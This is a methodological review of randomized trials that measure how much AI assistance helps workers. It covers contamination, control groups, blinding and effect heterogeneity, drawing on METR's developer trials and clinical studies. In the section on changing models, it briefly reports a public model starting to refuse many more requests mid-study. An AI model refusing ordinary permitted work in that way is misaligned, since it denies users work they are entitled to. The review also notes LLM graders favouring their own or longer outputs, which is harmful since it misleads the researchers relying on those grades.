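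Another early experiment, by Sandoval and colleagues, used a weaker version of Codex and only the C programming language. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) reports that the experiment found about 10% more security bugs with AI. Perry and colleagues consider that result inconclusive, and their own C task also gave mixed results.

Later experiments suggest that the problem persisted with better tools, but they provide less evidence about whether AI makes it worse. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers worked both with and without GitHub Copilot. They produced more working code with Copilot, but nobody wrote a fully secure solution with or without it. When everyone fails, a pass-or-fail measure can't detect a difference, even if the programs from one condition have far more security holes. *The Impact of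 AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026) compared paid and free versions of Google's Gemini among 159 developers, without randomizing security training or experience, and found no significant difference in security between the two versions.

### Code that someone else has to change

Some flaws cause trouble only when another developer has to work on the code. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested for these flaws in a two-stage experiment that began in late 2024. In the first stage, developers added a feature to a Java web application, 39 with AI and 37 without. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of those solutions to extend without AI. Of the 75 who finished, 40 had received code written with AI and 35 code written without it.

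The second group of developers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.56). An automated maintainability score, on a scale from 1 to 10, averaged 8.49 for the AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the other code. Tests covered about 70% of the code in both arms.

The overall scores were similar, but the flaws differed. Developers who extended AI-assisted code more often made an already complicated method worse (55% of solutions versus 31%) and more often added a long, tangled condition (18% versus 3%). Developers who extended code written without AI more often passed around many loose numbers and strings instead of grouping them (26% versus 8%). Borg and colleagues made 18 such comparisons, so about one would look significant by chance.

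Random assignment in the second stage made the two groups of new developers comparable, but it didn't do the same for the developers who wrote the original code. In the first stage, the researchers had let developers who liked AI use it, and the group without AI included more advanced Java programmers, so differences in the code may partly reflect who wrote it. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second stage finished, and the trial could reliably detect only fairly large effects. There was no sign that AI-assisted code was much harder to maintain, but the trial can't rule out a moderate difference. It also mostly predates agents that write whole features.

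### When everyone makes the same mistake

Errors also matter more when many people make the same one. AI can cause this by giving its users similar suggestions. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) randomly assigned about 300 people to write very short stories with no AI ideas, one idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were more like one another.

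Similar stories are not shared errors, because a story has no correct answer. A diagnosis does, so the same influence can be harmful. Von Felten and colleagues gave people a model that suggested dengue too often, and the participants began choosing dengue even before they saw its advice. Someone else who had used that model would have been less likely to catch the mistake when giving a second opinion.

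Suppose two people check every case, and a mistake gets through only if both make it. If each is wrong with probability p, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. Without AI, suppose each person is wrong in 10% of cases and their errors are independent, so both are wrong in 1% of cases. AI then lowers each person's error rate to 8%. If the errors remain independent, only 0.6% of cases go wrong. But a correlation of just 0.05 brings the figure back to 1%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to nearly 3%. A trial that scored each person separately would report an improvement, while the pair let through almost three times as many mistakes.

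The example exaggerates the contrast, because people make some of the same errors even without AI, since some cases are hard for everyone. The net effect depends on whether AI increases the correlation between people's errors by enough to outweigh the drop in individual errors.

Consulting a different AI product may not provide an independent check either. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues ran through three AI scribes, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace. Two of the three scribes recorded the thumb splint as applied.

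To measure shared errors, researchers need several participants in each arm to work on the same cases. They can then pair participants within each arm and count how often both give the same wrong answer. Many vignette trials already collect this data because they give the same few cases to dozens of physicians.

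## What can serve as the control group when most people already use AI?

METR's trial in early 2025 depended on 16 developers agreeing to do about half their tasks without AI. When METR started a second trial that August, fewer developers were willing to do so. One original participant wanted to help but felt torn about coming back, saying, "I really like using AI!"

### METR's second trial

METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten from the first trial and 47 new. METR again randomized which tasks they could use AI for. More of the developers now used agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

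| Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, but that these figures are very weak evidence of how much, mainly because of the people and tasks missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

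Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for 30 of them and cut it by 5% for the other 70. If she submits only the 70, the trial will show a saving of 5%, but the saving over all her work is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 5% = 18.5%. A larger trial would only estimate the 5% more precisely. A trial also underestimates the average saving in the same way if some developers stay out of it because AI helps them a great deal.

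This is why METR thinks its estimates of the time saved are probably too small. The argument assumes that developers can tell roughly which tasks AI would speed up. If the developer in the example had withheld 30 tasks at random, the trial's estimate would have been right on average. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about AI's average effect, so their expectations about particular tasks may be unreliable too. But someone who expects to save 18 hours on a task probably does save some time, so METR's reading seems more likely.

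The pay cut makes it harder to compare the two trials. METR attributes most of the refusals to developers' higher expectations of AI, but it cut pay as the tools improved, so it can't cleanly separate the two causes. The new developers also worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The returning developers allow a closer comparison with the first trial, but there were only ten, and they had chosen to come back.

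### Tasks that developers abandoned

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Suppose half of all tasks take 60 minutes without AI and the other half take 300, and AI halves both times. The average is 180 minutes without AI and 90 with it. If developers give up on half of the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for finished tasks in the control arm falls to 140 minutes. AI then appears to reduce the average time by 36% instead of 50%.

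Researchers can correct some of this by comparing tasks that developers expected to take equally long, as METR did in its first trial. That doesn't help when a developer abandons a task because it turned out harder than she expected.

METR is considering several changes to the design. Shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to one arm for the whole trial would stop them from choosing tasks with random assignment in mind. But developers in the control arm would have to give up AI completely, so even more might refuse to join, and researchers could no longer compare the same developer's work with and without AI.

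Researchers might have to pay participants much more to work without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and it had to estimate most salaries with an AI model. People also answer differently when the payment is hypothetical, so METR suggests actually taking away some respondents' access.

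### Which hours, and which tasks?

Time became harder to measure in the second trial because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. For example, if a task takes an hour by hand, a developer using an agent might spend 20 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, while the agent works for 40 minutes in between. The task still takes an hour, but she has saved two-thirds of her own working time. Counting only her working time gives a better estimate of the benefit if she used the 40 minutes well, but it ignores the effort of switching between tasks. Developers told METR that they found it hard to say how long such tasks had taken.

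AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. This is called task substitution, and it can make AI look more useful than it is. For example, a researcher might have 36 hours of ordinary work on which AI makes no difference. She would also like an interactive dashboard for her data, which would take 20 hours to build by hand and two with AI. In a trial that included all of this work, AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32%. But without AI she would never have built the dashboard, and AI saves her no time on the rest of her work. Her actual gain is a dashboard that takes two hours to build and is evidently worth less than 20 hours of her time.

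METR's survey fits this explanation. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. These are people's own estimates, so the difference between the answers is more informative than their size.

In METR's second trial, substitution would have raised the estimated time saving, while the withheld tasks would have lowered it. METR judged that the withheld tasks and missing developers were the more serious problem. Developers also reported that the same task description sometimes led to different finished work in the two conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote.

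### Control participants who use AI anyway

METR's developers refused to join or left tasks out, but participants can also agree to work without AI and then use it, which researchers call contamination. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run, or were running, trials of AI assistance. One expected more cheating than in drug trials, where people in the control arm usually can't get the drug. In an AI trial, a participant with internet access can open a chatbot in another tab.

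Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking AI sites on the network and monitoring what the control arm does. Some also proposed an amnesty after the trial, in which participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Bonuses for good work make participants try harder, as they might in a real job, but also give the control arm a reason to cheat.

Contamination usually shrinks the intention-to-treat estimate, which still counts these people as controls. Researchers can correct for it with the same division that Cui and colleagues used for Copilot. Suppose 90% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm use AI, and the AI arm scores 12 points higher on average. Being assigned to the AI arm changed whether people used AI in only 60% of cases. If the assignment made no difference to everyone else, those 60% must account for the whole gap:

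effect of use = difference in scores / difference in use = 12 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 20 points

The invented figures below show where the 12 points come from. AI adds 20 points to the score of anyone who uses it, and the people who use it in either arm would score only 40 without it.

| Participants | Share | Average score in control arm | Average score in AI arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI in either arm | 30% | 60 | 60 |
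| Use AI only if assigned to it | 60% | 60 | 80 |
| Use AI in neither arm | 10% | 60 | 60 |
| Everyone | 100% | 60 | 72 |

Comparing people who used AI with people who didn't, regardless of assignment, is unfair because weaker participants were more likely to cheat. In this example, users in both arms average 70 and non-users average 60, so AI appears to add only 10 points. Excluding everyone who broke the rules doesn't fix this. The remaining 70% of the control arm average 60 and the remaining 90% of the AI arm average 73.3, a difference of 13.3. An amnesty is therefore more useful for learning how many people used AI, which the correction requires, than for deciding whom to exclude.

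*First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a crossover trial in which 101 physicians wrote assessments and management plans, and the researchers recorded whether the physicians used AI for each case. The researchers also compared the answers by actual AI use, but called that analysis exploratory and non-causal because a physician's skill and the case's difficulty could both affect whether the physician used AI.

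### What the correction assumes

Dividing the difference in scores by the difference in use gives the right answer only under several assumptions. Assignment must be random, and it must affect scores only by changing whether people use AI. The second condition fails if people in the control arm are disappointed and put in less effort, or if the AI arm also gets training that would have helped without the AI. There must be no participants who would use AI only if assigned to work without it. One participant's use must not affect another's score.

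The calculation also counts each person as either using AI or not. Someone in the control arm who asks a free chatbot one question counts the same as someone in the AI arm who spends an hour with a much better model.

Even when all this holds, the 20 points are an average for the 60% whose use depended on their assignment. The trial can't show how much AI helped the 30% who used it regardless of assignment, because they score 60 in either arm and nobody observed what they would have scored without AI. In a workplace, these might be the most enthusiastic users, whose gains an employer would particularly like to know.

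*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) describes an online trial in Argentina in which the researchers suspected 13% of the control group of using AI. The trial asked 1,174 adults to reply to an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution, and it gave a random group an assistant running GPT-4.1. Participants could earn up to about $18 for good answers. AI use still differed between the two groups by about 70 percentage points.

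Among participants with less education, access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations. This is a very large effect, and Cruces and colleagues regard it as conservative because of the contamination. Dividing it by 0.7, the difference in use between the arms, gives an effect of about 1.8 for those whose use depended on their assignment. This correction is uncertain because AI use in the control arm was only suspected. If 30% of the control arm had actually used AI, the difference in use would have been only about 54 percentage points and the corrected effect about 2.3. The intention-to-treat estimate would still be 1.24, which is a good reason to report it first.

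Correction becomes less useful as contamination grows. If 70% of the control arm in the invented trial used AI instead of 30%, the difference in use would fall to 20 points, and a 20-point effect would appear as a four-point difference between the arms. Detecting it would take about nine times as many participants as with 30% contamination.

### When the benefit reaches the control arm through colleagues

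Even if control participants follow every rule and chatbots are blocked on their computers, they can still benefit from other people's use of AI. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried about this spillover most in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces, where people naturally share what they learn.

Suppose doctors solve 10 of 20 cases without AI and 14 with it, while doctors who lack AI but talk to colleagues who have it solve 11. If researchers randomize doctors within each clinic, they compare 14 with 11 and report a gain of three cases. If they randomize whole clinics, they compare 14 with 10 and find the full gain of four.

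*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing the unit of randomization based on how participants affect one another. If participants share advice within clinics but not between them, the clinic is the right unit. If doctors rotate between clinics, researchers may need to randomize larger groups, such as hospital networks, which usually means recruiting many more participants.

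Researchers can also measure the spillover by randomly assigning clinics to give the AI to all of their doctors, half of them or none. In the example, doctors without AI would average 11 cases in clinics where half the doctors have it and 10 in clinics where none do, a spillover of one case. A health system planning to give the AI to only some of its staff would want to know that number.

Randomizing clinics doesn't prevent contamination, because doctors in the control clinics can still use AI on their phones. A shorter trial with participants who don't know each other reduces both problems and is easier to supervise, but it can't show what happens when colleagues use AI together for months. Paskov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and control, because the arms are hardest to keep separate in the settings most like ordinary work.

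### Models that change during the trial

A drug company can make a single batch of tablets for a whole trial, but a model that participants reach over the internet may change without notice, as may its instructions, safety filters and tools. One cybersecurity researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a publicly available model, nominally unchanged, had begun refusing many more requests while the researcher's team was designing its experiment. The team no longer had access to the earlier version.

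If everyone in the AI arm gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control arm can still be fair, but the result is harder to interpret. Suppose the AI raises scores by 5 points in the first month of a trial and by 15 in the second, after an update. If equal numbers of people take part each month, the average gain will be 10 points, which neither version produced.

An update can also make a comparison unfair. If some clinics get the new version before others, a difference in their results might come from the model rather than from the staff or patients. In a trial comparing two training courses for AI users, people who took one course might by chance have done more of their tasks after the update. The risk is greater in longer trials, so the problem is worst for questions about habit or lost skill, which take longer to study.

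The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted developers to keep fixed model versions available for the length of a study and to label every change. Researchers can already choose a dated version of some models, and should record the settings and instructions as well as the model's name. They could also ask the system the same set of questions every day. If the answers changed suddenly, they would know which dates to examine separately, though not how much the update affected participants.

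### Four possible control groups

So far, control groups have mostly worked without AI. Paskov and colleagues found that what researchers give them instead varies widely, from internet search to other software or the help of human experts. Uplift is always measured against one of these alternatives, and several interviewees wanted researchers to state more clearly which technology or way of working the AI replaces.

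| Control arm | What the difference measures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The whole effect of having AI | People refuse, cheat or hold tasks back |
| Web search | What a chatbot adds to information already online | Search engines now include AI answers |
| Last year's model | What an upgrade adds | The effect of the older model stays unknown |
| Usual practice | What a new tool adds to whatever people already use | Usual practice varies and keeps changing |

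A control arm without AI is still the right choice for measuring the total effect of AI on work, or for estimating what would happen in an outage. It is less relevant to an employer whose staff will use a chatbot whatever the employer decides. Suppose 60% of them already use a public chatbot that raises their scores by 10 points, and a new company tool would raise anyone's score by 12 points over no AI. If all staff use the new tool and it replaces the chatbot, scores rise by an average of 12 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 points over usual practice. The employer should weigh the cost of the tool against that gain.

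If the control group follows its usual practice, participants can use public chatbots without contaminating the trial. The researchers do need to record what people used. Otherwise, a small difference between the groups could mean either that the new tool is poor or that the control group already had something nearly as good. The Oxford trial let its control group use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine. A control group recruited for the same trial now would probably include many chatbot users.

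Employers can often create a control group cheaply. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies tend to introduce new software in stages because they can't give it to everyone at once. If a company randomly chooses who gets it first, the people still waiting serve as the control group, and nobody has to give up a tool they already have. The comparison ends when the last group gets access, so it can't detect effects that take longer to appear.

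Studies of whether AI could help people cause harm have usually used web search as the control. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition of uplift that compares a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". But the status quo now also includes freely available models, which someone planning an attack can use alongside a search engine.

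A developer deciding whether to release a new model might therefore compare it with the models people can already get. This shows what the release would add, but it can hide a large cumulative change. Suppose novices complete a dangerous task 5% of the time with web search, and 8%, 12%, 17% and 24% of the time with four successive models. A trial at each step would find an increase of three to seven points, even though the success rate rose almost fivefold overall. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. Including a small web-search arm in every trial would show the total increase, if the researchers could keep participants in that arm from using AI.

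### Comparing two models

METR has since tried using an older model as the control. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), it randomly assigned participants to work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (one that further trains an existing model) run as fast as possible.

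People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in 8 hours. METR describes this as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

This design avoids several problems in METR's second trial. Participants can't hold back the tasks on which AI would help most, because everyone does the same one. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part. Counting only active time excludes the hours when an agent is running and the participant is doing something else, though it also leaves out how long an employer would wait for the result.

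The pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. If people using Opus 4.6 worked twice as fast as people without AI, the pilot's 1.8-fold gain from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 would mean that people using Fable 5 worked 3.6 times as fast. But if Opus 4.6 made the task take 19% longer, as AI did in METR's first trial, people using Fable 5 would be only about 1.5 times as fast as people without AI.

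The 1.8 figure also doesn't measure how much better the finished scripts were. In a hypothetical case, people with the older model might cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in four hours, then to 18 after another four. People with the newer model might reach 18 minutes after 4.4 hours and 17 after eight. By METR's measure, the second group would have worked 1.8 times as fast, but their final scripts would be only one minute faster. On a task where progress doesn't slow down like this, the same 1.8 could mean a much better final result.

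The ratio may also be quite different on other work. A script's running time is easy to measure, so an agent can try a change, time it and try again with little help. Part of the gain might therefore come from Fable 5 being better at doing the task alone. Running both models without a participant would help show how much the people contributed. Many research tasks have no measure as simple as running time, and choosing the right problem can matter more than solving it quickly. METR gave every participant the same problem, so the pilot could not measure whether a better model helps researchers choose problems.

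## What happens when participants know they have the AI?

In a drug trial, the control arm can take a placebo, a pill that looks like the drug but has no active ingredient. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors don't know who got which pill. Patients in both arms then have the same hopes, so hope can't explain a difference in recovery.

A chatbot is much harder to imitate. Participants read its answers and decide what to do with them, so a fake chatbot would also have to write answers. The fake would be a second assistant if its answers were useful, and participants would notice or be misled if they were useless or wrong. Paskov and colleagues report that blinding participants is often infeasible for this reason, so an estimate of uplift may partly reflect what people expect of AI.

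Simpler AI tools can be tested against a placebo. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, compared a program that flags possible polyps with a sham version. The alerts appeared on a monitor that only an observer could see, and the observer reported them to the endoscopist. Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 34% of patients with the real program and 28% with the sham (odds ratio 1.36, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79). Earlier unblinded trials had also found a benefit, and this result makes it unlikely that expectation explains all of that benefit. But blinding changed how the tool was used, because endoscopists normally see the alerts themselves.

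### Which way does knowing push the estimate?

Knowing who has the AI can change how people behave in both arms of the trial. The last column compares the trial's estimate with the effect the AI's output would have if nobody changed their effort or reporting.

| What participants do | Arm | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Try harder because they expect to do well with AI | AI | Too high |
| Make less effort because they expect the AI to cope | AI | Too low |
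| Try harder to prove they can manage without AI | No AI | Too low |
| Give up sooner because they feel shortchanged | No AI | Too high |
| Do or report what they think the researchers want | Both | Usually too high |

These biases can partly cancel out. Suppose the AI's output raises scores by 8 points. In the AI arm, enthusiasm adds 3 points and careless checking lowers scores by 2, while participants in the control arm score 4 points higher because they try harder. The measured effect will be 8 + 3 − 2 − 4 = 5 points. It would also be 5 points if the output raised scores by only 2 and the only bias were the 3 points from enthusiasm.

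Self-reports are especially vulnerable to bias when participants know they have the AI, because giving a higher rating is easier than solving another case. In METR's trial, for example, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

### Experiments with AI that does nothing

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people they have AI support that doesn't exist. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, told people that an AI would monitor their stress through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles, but nothing adjusted the puzzles. In the second of two experiments, they analysed data from 75 people who each attempted 40 puzzles with the sham AI and 40 without it.

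In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) asked 64 people to identify letters that flashed on a screen. A sham AI supposedly adapted the pace to their stress, as measured by sensors on their skin. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse, but sometimes told them it had predictive AI or an AI-driven biosensor.

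| Experiment | Expectation | Performance without AI | Performance with sham AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosch and colleagues | 24.4 puzzles solved with AI, 21.1 without | 60.8% solved | 61.2% solved |
| Kloft and colleagues | Speed with AI rated 62 out of 100, where 50 means no difference | 89.4% correct, 611 ms | 90.1% correct, 604 ms |
| Von Felten and colleagues (predictive AI) | 5.6 out of 7 with AI, 3.6 without | 9.0% errors | 8.2% errors |

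Expectations rose in all three experiments, but only Kloft and colleagues found a clear change in performance. Their participants responded about 1% faster with the sham AI. Practice made a bigger difference, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first. It is unclear whether belief in the AI caused the speedup with the sham AI, because the speedup was similar among people who said afterwards that they had not believed in the AI.

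Kloft and colleagues also tried to lower expectations by telling half the participants that the system had worsened earlier users' performance and raised their stress, but these participants still tended to expect a benefit. In an online follow-up, people who had to pass a comprehension test on the negative description no longer expected more correct answers with the AI, but they still expected to be faster. A short warning may therefore not be enough to give participants neutral expectations.

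Von Felten and colleagues told participants that an unmodified mouse had "predictive AI". In interviews, participants described it as smoother and faster, and nobody suspected a deception. But their questionnaire ratings of workload and usability did not improve significantly. A trial that relied on the interviews could have wrongly reported that the AI helped.

These results suggest that expectation has little effect on performance in short, simple tasks, but they don't rule out effects that would matter in a trial. The test statistic reported by Kosch and colleagues implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5 to +6 percentage points for the effect on puzzles solved, which includes effects larger than the 2-point benefit estimated in the first GPT-4 trial with physicians. Sham AI produces no work that people can hand in as their own, so these experiments provide little evidence about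 slackening.

Expectations might also affect how people take risks. Aalto University's *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking* reports that people with high expectations of a sham enhancement made riskier decisions. In a real trial, this could raise or lower performance, depending on whether the riskier decisions turned out well.

### Real models with misleading descriptions

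Researchers can study expectations about real chatbots by changing the description without changing the model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Before using the model, participants saw a page that described it either accurately or as a better or worse model from the same family. They then used it to recreate an image, write to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

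Before they started, people whose model had been oversold rated its intelligence 5.5 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for people whose model had been undersold. The gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of the finished work depended on the model's real ability, not on its description. GPT-5 graded the work and was also one of the models tested, so it may have favoured its own output. That is less of a problem when comparing descriptions, because people with equally capable models produced work of similar quality whichever description they had read.

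On the acronym task, the oversold group's answers were about twice as close to the model's wording as the other group's (a similarity of 0.32, compared with 0.17). This could be slackening, with people accepting more of what a supposedly excellent model wrote. But researchers can't oversell the best model or undersell the worst, so the oversold group had weaker models on average, which may explain some of the difference in copying.

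Expectations can also affect how people experience a conversation. Scientific American describes an experiment in which people who expected a "caring" AI reported a more positive interaction than people who expected one with bad intentions, although everyone used the same program. Researchers who measure satisfaction should therefore describe each arm to its participants in equally favourable terms, or at least report what they told them.

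### What researchers can still blind

The people who grade participants' work usually don't need to know which arm it came from, even when the participants do. The trials with physicians and the Kenyan trial used blinded assessors. Blinding prevents graders from scoring work more leniently because it was AI-assisted, but it can't correct for participants changing how hard they tried because they knew their arm.

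Blinding analysts prevents them from making choices that favour the result they want. They can work with arms labelled only A and B, and write the analysis code and decide which participants to exclude before learning which arm had the AI. Morabito and colleagues removed and replaced ten participants for suspected automation or low effort, without knowing which description each had seen and before analysing any outcomes. If they had known, they might have been more suspicious of participants whose results didn't fit the one they wanted.

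A trial that compares two models can also blind participants by putting both models behind the same interface, though users may still recognize a model by its speed or style. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports a comparison of four systems in which experts saw pairs of answers in random order without the systems' names. The researchers treated the comparison of answers with citations as secondary, because a system's choice of sources and citation style could identify it.

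### When the writing gives the arm away

Graders can recognize AI-assisted work from its headings, bullet points, stock phrases or unusually clean spelling. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated diagnoses and treatment plans from doctors and from Google's AMIE system without being told the source. They rated the overall quality as similar, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. A busy doctor and a chatbot are likely to write plans that look different, so removing the names may not be enough to blind the graders.

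Researchers can put all the work into a common template, or have someone rewrite it in a common style. A second person should check that the rewriter has not corrected a mistake or dropped a warning. Rewriting is unsuitable when the trial measures clarity, because it could erase a real benefit of the AI.

Researchers can test the blinding by asking graders to guess the arm and calculating an index:

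blinding index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

An index of 0 means there were as many right guesses as wrong ones, 1 means every guess was right, and −1 means every guess was wrong. "Don't know" answers count only in the denominator. Researchers should calculate the index separately for each arm, since a grader who attributes everything to AI will score 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the other.

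A negative index can be a problem too. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read case discussions by medical experts and by an AI called CaBot. They identified the source correctly in only 16 of 62 attempts, which gives an overall index of about −0.5 if unsure answers count as wrong. Even if the two guesses about each case are counted as one decision, chance would produce a result this far from 50% only about 1% of the time. The physicians apparently noticed a difference between the texts but tended to mistake the AI's text for the human's. They then rated CaBot higher, so any preference for writing they thought was human could have helped the AI.

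It is safer to ask graders to guess after they finish scoring, so that guessing doesn't influence the scores. Even then, a high index doesn't prove that graders were biased. They may have guessed "AI" because the work was better and they expected AI to improve it.

### When a language model does the grading

A language model used as the grader may also overrate text from a related model, which is one possible reason why GPT-4.1's grades showed a larger benefit than physicians' grades did in the Kenyan quality study. If the grader gives both arms 5 points too many, the error cancels out, but if it gives AI-assisted work 8 points too many and unaided work 5 too many, it inflates the measured benefit by 3 points.

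*Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a field experiment in which a language model scored documents 4.9 points higher than human raters did. This bias did not differ significantly between conditions, and the paper concludes that it did not distort the results. But the model's scores were also sensitive to length. Pairs required to follow a structured way of working with AI scored about 5 points lower than pairs who used AI as they liked, and adjusting for word count reduced that difference by a third. A grader can therefore inflate scores equally across arms on average and still give one arm higher scores for writing more.

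The grader's prompt can also reveal what the researchers expect. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026), language models graded other models' written answers about short clips. An audit found that the prompt had included an expected score based on earlier human results, which raised the grades. The researchers removed the expected score and had the same answers graded again. They also used graders from three model families so that no single family would dominate the scores. In a trial of AI assistance, researchers should check prompts and file names for anything that reveals the arm and, within each arm, compare the model's grades with those of blinded human graders.

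### Is expectation part of the effect?

According to Paskov and colleagues, researchers have to choose whether to treat participants' expectations as a source of error or as part of realistic AI use. Treating them as error makes sense for measuring what a model contributes, for example to compare it with another model, while counting them as part of realistic use makes sense for predicting what will happen when an employer introduces the model, because staff will know they have it.

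In this invented example, a company is considering an upgrade, and the scores depend on both the model and its description.

| | Described as the old model | Described as the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 62 |
| New model | 65 | 67 |

The new model adds 5 points when the description is held constant. If the company announces the upgrade, scores rise 7 points, from 60 to 67. Both figures are correct, but attributing all 7 points to the model overstates its contribution by 2.

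Expectation can also change how much the model helps. Suppose people who know they have the new model check its answers less carefully, so the bottom-right score is 63 instead of 67. The announced upgrade then adds only 3 points. The new model adds 5 points if everyone thinks they have the old one, but only 1 if everyone thinks they have the new one, so it no longer has a single effect that can be separated from expectation.

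To measure the model's contribution, researchers should hide its identity where they can and give both arms the same instructions and incentives. They could also randomize how they describe the model separately from the model itself, as Morabito and colleagues did, to find out whether participants' expectations affect the results. For a tool that only gives alerts, researchers may be able to use a sham version.

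To predict the effect of deployment, researchers should give participants the same product name, training and promises that future users will get. Participants in the control arm should work as usual and know what staff without the tool would normally know. Hiding the model's identity would make the trial less realistic.

Participants' expectations in a trial may not match those of workers using the tool on the job. Volunteers may be more enthusiastic than people whose employer makes them use it, and their excitement may fade after a few weeks. Researchers can ask both arms how well they expect to do, just after assignment and again later. If the benefit shrinks as expectations fall, the early result is probably a poor forecast of the benefit in the workplace, although participants' experience with the tool could also explain both changes.

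## How do effects differ between people and tasks, and how large must a trial be?

Enthusiastic volunteers and reluctant employees may gain different amounts from the same AI, and so may novices and experts. Statisticians call this variation effect heterogeneity. They describe it with the conditional average treatment effect, which is the average effect among people or tasks that share some characteristic:

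τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

As before, Y(1) and Y(0) are a person's outcomes with and without the AI. X is something researchers know before the trial starts, such as years of experience. In this invented example, half the staff are novices and half are experts.

| Staff | Score without AI | Score with AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Experts | 80 | 72 | −8 |
| Everyone | 65 | 65 | 0 |

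Suppose an AI assistant raises novices' scores by 8 points and lowers experts' scores by 8, and a trial enrolls equal numbers of each. The average effect is zero, so if the trial reported only that, readers might conclude that the AI makes no difference. But an employer with the same mix of staff could raise its average score by 4 points by giving the AI only to novices. The average effect also depends on who takes part. At a firm where three-quarters of the staff are novices, giving the AI to everyone would raise the average score by 4 points.

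### Do novices gain most?

The best-known evidence that effects differ between people comes from customer service. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best and most experienced agents got slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. Because the study was not a randomized trial, its estimates assume that agents who got the assistant early would otherwise have changed in the same way as those who got it late.

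The assistant had learned from successful agents' conversations, and *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes it as passing on their practices to novices. The best agents presumably had less to learn from it.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomized trial of 5,940 customer-service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in early 2024, about half of them had an assistant, based on Alibaba's Qwen models, that suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it. Access raised customers' ratings by only 0.04 points overall on a five-point scale. But ratings rose by 0.81 points for the fifth of agents who had been rated lowest before the trial, and fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth.

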